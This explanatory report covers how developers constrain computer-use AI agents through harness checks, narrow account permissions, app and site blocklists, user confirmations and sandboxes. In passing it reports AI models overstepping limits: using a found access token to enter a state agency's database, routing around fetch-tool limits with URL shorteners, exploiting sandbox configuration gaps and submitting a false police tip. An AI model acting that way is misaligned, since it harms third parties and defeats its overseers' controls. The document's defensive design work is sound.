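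Attackers deliberately change the mix of situations an agent faces. *SCARCE* (2026) accounts for this by estimating a model's failure rate for a chosen share of hostile users, which can be adjusted. A company could similarly test its expense agent on missing receipts, expired sessions and malicious emails separately, then recalculate the overall failure rate as the share of each changes. The estimate would still leave out any situation the company hadn't thought to test.

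## What can put an action out of an agent's reach?

A company can't test its expense agent in every situation, so it may want to make some actions impossible, such as approving a claim or emailing a stranger. Training can't guarantee this, because a language model gives at least a small probability to every action it can write. The harness, the user's account and the network can each block an action, no matter how likely the model is to choose it.

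### Why training leaves every action possible

The model writes an action one token at a time. For each token, it calculates a score z for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so any finite score gives it a probability above zero. Training can lower the score, but a token that scores 20 points below the leading one is still about one 500-millionth as likely. The probability of a whole action, such as click(640, 200), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too.

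The remaining probability may be too small to matter. An action with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will never happen in practice, and the computer rounds much smaller values to zero. But rates too low to show up in a test can matter at scale. If an agent takes a harmful action at one step in a million, and a service completes 10,000 tasks a day with 300 steps per task, the action will happen about three times a day.

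The probability also depends on the history h, so it may be much higher on a screen that an attacker designed.

### What sampling and inability rule out

Sampling settings can exclude an action on a particular screen. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most probable token. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable choices until their probabilities add up to a set total, then drops the rest. The invented policy from earlier gave 0.90 to clicking "Submit", 0.07 to scrolling up and 0.03 to everything else. With the total set at 0.95, only "Submit" and scrolling remain, and rescaling makes their probabilities 0.93 and 0.07. Clicking "Cancel claim" then has a probability of zero. Real systems drop tokens instead of whole actions, but an action becomes impossible if any of its tokens is dropped.

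A different screen can make the action possible again. If the site warns that the claim is a duplicate, "Cancel claim" may become the most probable action, and both sampling methods would then allow it. What the agent sees can change between attempts even when the sampling method is fixed, which is why OpenCUA's results still varied when researchers turned off the randomness in its choices.

An action may also be out of reach because the agent can't do it correctly. A random password of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so an agent that doesn't know it won't guess it, even though the model gives every string some probability. But if the password appears in a file or on a page, the agent could find it and use it. Claude Mythos 5 got into a state agency's database with an access token it found in a public dashboard.

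Poor skill at using a screen is a weaker barrier. An agent that can't draw a signature today may be able to after an update, or may write a script that draws it. A clumsy agent can also cause what the user wanted to avoid, for example by aiming for "Save draft" and hitting the "Submit" button beside it.

### Checks in the harness

The harness can reject an action after the model has written it. Let g(a, h) be 1 if the harness accepts action a and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the harness carries out the action is

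P(carried out | h) = π(a | h) × g(a, h)

If g is 0, the product is also 0, however the model was trained. This guarantee holds only if the check recognises the action correctly and the agent cannot produce the same effect another way.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, lists 17 actions, including clicks, drags and typing. A developer can withhold any of them. The guide instructs developers to return an error if Claude calls a withheld action anyway. The model can still write the call, so the harness has to enforce the restriction.

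Removing primitive actions does little to limit what an agent can do. An agent without the typing action could click the letters on an on-screen keyboard, and one without mouse clicks could press Tab until it reached "Submit" and then press Enter. The probability that an agent submits a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the actions that submit it, so removing some of those actions leaves the others, which the agent may then choose more often. An agent that keeps the left click can still use it to open a menu, delete an email or send a payment.

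Checking where the click will land is more useful. In an OpenAI demonstration for developers, an agent has to open the pickup details for a parcel. The harness accepts only screenshots and left clicks inside the rectangle around one control, "Show pickup details". It looks up the rectangle again just before clicking, in case the page has moved since it approved the action. It also blocks the page's network requests and stops after six calls to the model. These rules prevent almost all wrong actions, but they also limit the agent to this one task.

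### Calls, clicks and scripts

The harness can check an action more easily when the action's meaning is explicit. The table compares three invented ways to submit the same claim.

| | Structured call | Screen action | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the harness receives | submit_claim(id=17, amount=42.60) | click(640, 200) | A block of Python code |
| What it can check directly | The operation, the claim and the amount | The type of action and its position | The text of the code |
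| What it has to find out elsewhere | Whether the amount matches the receipt | What is at that position, and what the form contains | What the code will do when it runs |

In a second demonstration from OpenAI, the agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge by calling named operations on named controls. A short comparison is enough to check each action. It allows typing only in the name field, and only the text "Mira", and it allows clicking only on "Create badge". This is simpler than the check in the parcel demonstration, which needed the control's position and size to decide whether a click was acceptable.

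On an ordinary desktop, the harness often lacks that information, although Tactile, the tool layer from Liu and colleagues, gets some of it from the accessibility tree. Tactile also splits risky actions that affect other people into separate steps for locating the control, drafting, verifying and submitting. For an expense claim, a program could then compare the completed form with the receipt before the form is submitted.

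Scripts are the hardest actions to check in advance because there is no general way to predict what a program will do without running it. A script can calculate its click positions as it runs, so its text may contain no positions to check. OpenAI still recommends code over separate screen actions for GPT-6 Astra, so it tells developers to run the code in an isolated environment that enforces execution limits and permission rules.

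A structured call can pass every check and still be wrong. Zhu and Cai note that arguments can be valid in form but mistaken in meaning, such as an amount of £42.60 for a journey that cost £24.60. A series of permitted calls can also produce a result that the rules forbid. If claims over £100 need a manager's approval, splitting one hotel bill into three claims of £90 would avoid that approval.

When an agent needs only a few possible actions, a developer can restrict it to a fixed list. In OpenAI's Decisions feature, the model picks from actions that the application has already written out in full, such as sending a customer's message to billing, to technical support or for review. The model cannot take an action that isn't on the list, whatever the context. This works for sorting messages but not for filing expenses, because nobody can list every amount and date beforehand.

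### Accounts with few permissions

An agent's account can directly limit what the agent can do. If the claims site gives the agent an account that can create claims but not approve them, the site's server will refuse an approval whether it comes from a click, a keyboard shortcut or a script. The same check would apply to the agent that sent a hotel reservation straight to the site's internal address, because the server can still look up the account's permissions.

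Restricting the account does not limit how the agent uses the permissions it keeps, so an agent that can create claims can still create false ones. The restriction also fails if the agent can use another account, for example because the employee is already signed in as a manager in the same browser. OpenAI recommends a fresh browser profile and keeping credentials out of screenshots and page text. Anthropic warns that working in applications that need a login raises the risk of a bad outcome from prompt injection.

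Many services don't offer permissions this narrow. A shop's customer account usually allows browsing, buying and changing the delivery address, with no option to allow only browsing. Creating separate accounts also takes work, and the agent has to stop and hand over any task that needs a permission it lacks.

### Blocked apps and websites

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for delegating office work, restricts Claude through both training and app blocks. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid stock trading, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says these guardrails "aren't absolute" and tells users not to rely on them in place of blocking sensitive apps. Cowork blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, automatically denies requests for apps on the user's own blocklist, and asks for permission before Claude uses any other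 app.

An agent blocked from using an app can sometimes still affect it. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening a link is sometimes enough to confirm a booking or cancel a subscription.

An action blocked through one route can also remain possible through another. Cowork first tries connectors (direct links to services such as Gmail and Slack), then a browser, and then the screen. If a user allowed a mail connector to read messages but not send them, and also approved a browser signed in to the same mailbox, the agent could still click "Send" in the browser.

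A list of permitted websites is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which blocks only the sites that someone thought to include. OpenAI advises developers to use network rules that allow only the sites a task requires. Such rules can work even when an agent finds an indirect route. For example, Claude models used URL-shortening services to get around limits in a fetch tool, but network rules can still block the site that a short link leads to.

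An approved site can still contain a malicious message or a form that the agent should leave alone. The list of approved sites also stops the agent from doing useful things its user didn't foresee. If the train company moves its receipts to a new web address, the expense agent can't fetch them until someone updates the list.

### Asking the user first

Requiring a user's confirmation can make it safe enough to give an agent permissions that would otherwise be too risky. OpenAI's guidance requires the user's approval for purchases, sending data, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, presumably because a page can pass the text to its server before anyone clicks "Submit". Google's Gemini app for Mac also has users approve key actions.

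Either the model or the harness can ask the user to confirm an action. OpenAI's Operator, a model that learned to ask, did so in 92% of the test cases that called for confirmation. If users caught nine in ten of the bad actions they were asked about, about 17% of bad actions would still go through (1 − 0.92 × 0.9). If the harness asked every time confirmation was needed, 10% would. This assumes the harness can recognise every action that needs approval, which is much easier for a named action like submit_claim than for a screen click like click(640, 200).

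Claude can return several actions in one response, so it may fill in a claim and submit it in a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who use confirmations to check before each action runs. One approval at the start of the turn would cover a submission the user hadn't yet seen.

Even a well-timed prompt depends on the person reading it. Zhu and Cai argue that people can grow used to prompts, misunderstand the risk or approve whatever the agent confidently recommends. They also note that asking about every action can defeat the purpose of delegating. There is little evidence on how well people review prompts over time. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Zhu and Cai discuss, has approval prompts and other forms of human control. Its designers tested it with benchmarks, simulated users, interviews and safety tests, but the results don't show that frequent approvals stay effective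 over long periods or with many tasks.

### Isolated machines

An isolated machine limits the damage from actions that the other checks fail to stop. It may be a container or a virtual machine with no personal files and restricted network access. If the agent deletes everything on it, the user can start a new one. As long as the isolation works, the agent's actions affect nothing outside the machine.

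Isolating an agent also limits the work it can do, as Anthropic's products show. When Cowork runs in the cloud, Anthropic gives each session a temporary environment that can't reach the user's network and disappears when the session ends. When Cowork operates the user's own screen, nothing separates Claude from the applications, so it can use an internal dashboard that exists only on that computer. An expense agent on an isolated machine would need a copy of the receipt and a way to reach the claims site, and each connection gives it a way to affect something outside the machine.

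In Anthropic's experience, the weak point of sandboxes has been their configuration. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of the company's sandbox tooling to reach something off limits. It found that some settings left gaps and that models had used some of those gaps, although nothing outside the sandbox was compromised. Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss things, so it lowers the risk but doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that having no network connection does.

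A faulty boundary can also go unnoticed for months. The cybersecurity tests that reached real companies were supposed to have no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records that it thought might involve internet access and found three incidents. The search missed a set of records from other tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records to share with the evaluator METR. These included a fourth incident, from January.

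### Turning off the live internet

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The UK AI Security Institute has made a similar change. Its cybersecurity tests allowed internet access by default when Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, but Anthropic says they no longer do.

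A test without an internet connection can't send a false tip to the Philadelphia police, whatever the model does. Anthropic could therefore prevent a repeat in its evaluations without knowing why Haiku submitted the form. But the suspension doesn't cover ordinary work inside the company, and one of the cases Anthropic disclosed, the search of the state agency's database, came from a researcher's statistics project.

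Testing offline also makes it harder to learn how agents behave on the live web. Developers have to build or save copies of websites, and these lack the changes, faults and strangers' messages that agents meet in real use. A model may also recognise a copy as a test and act differently. Customers can't keep agents offline for most tasks, because tasks such as filing an expense claim on a website need a connection.
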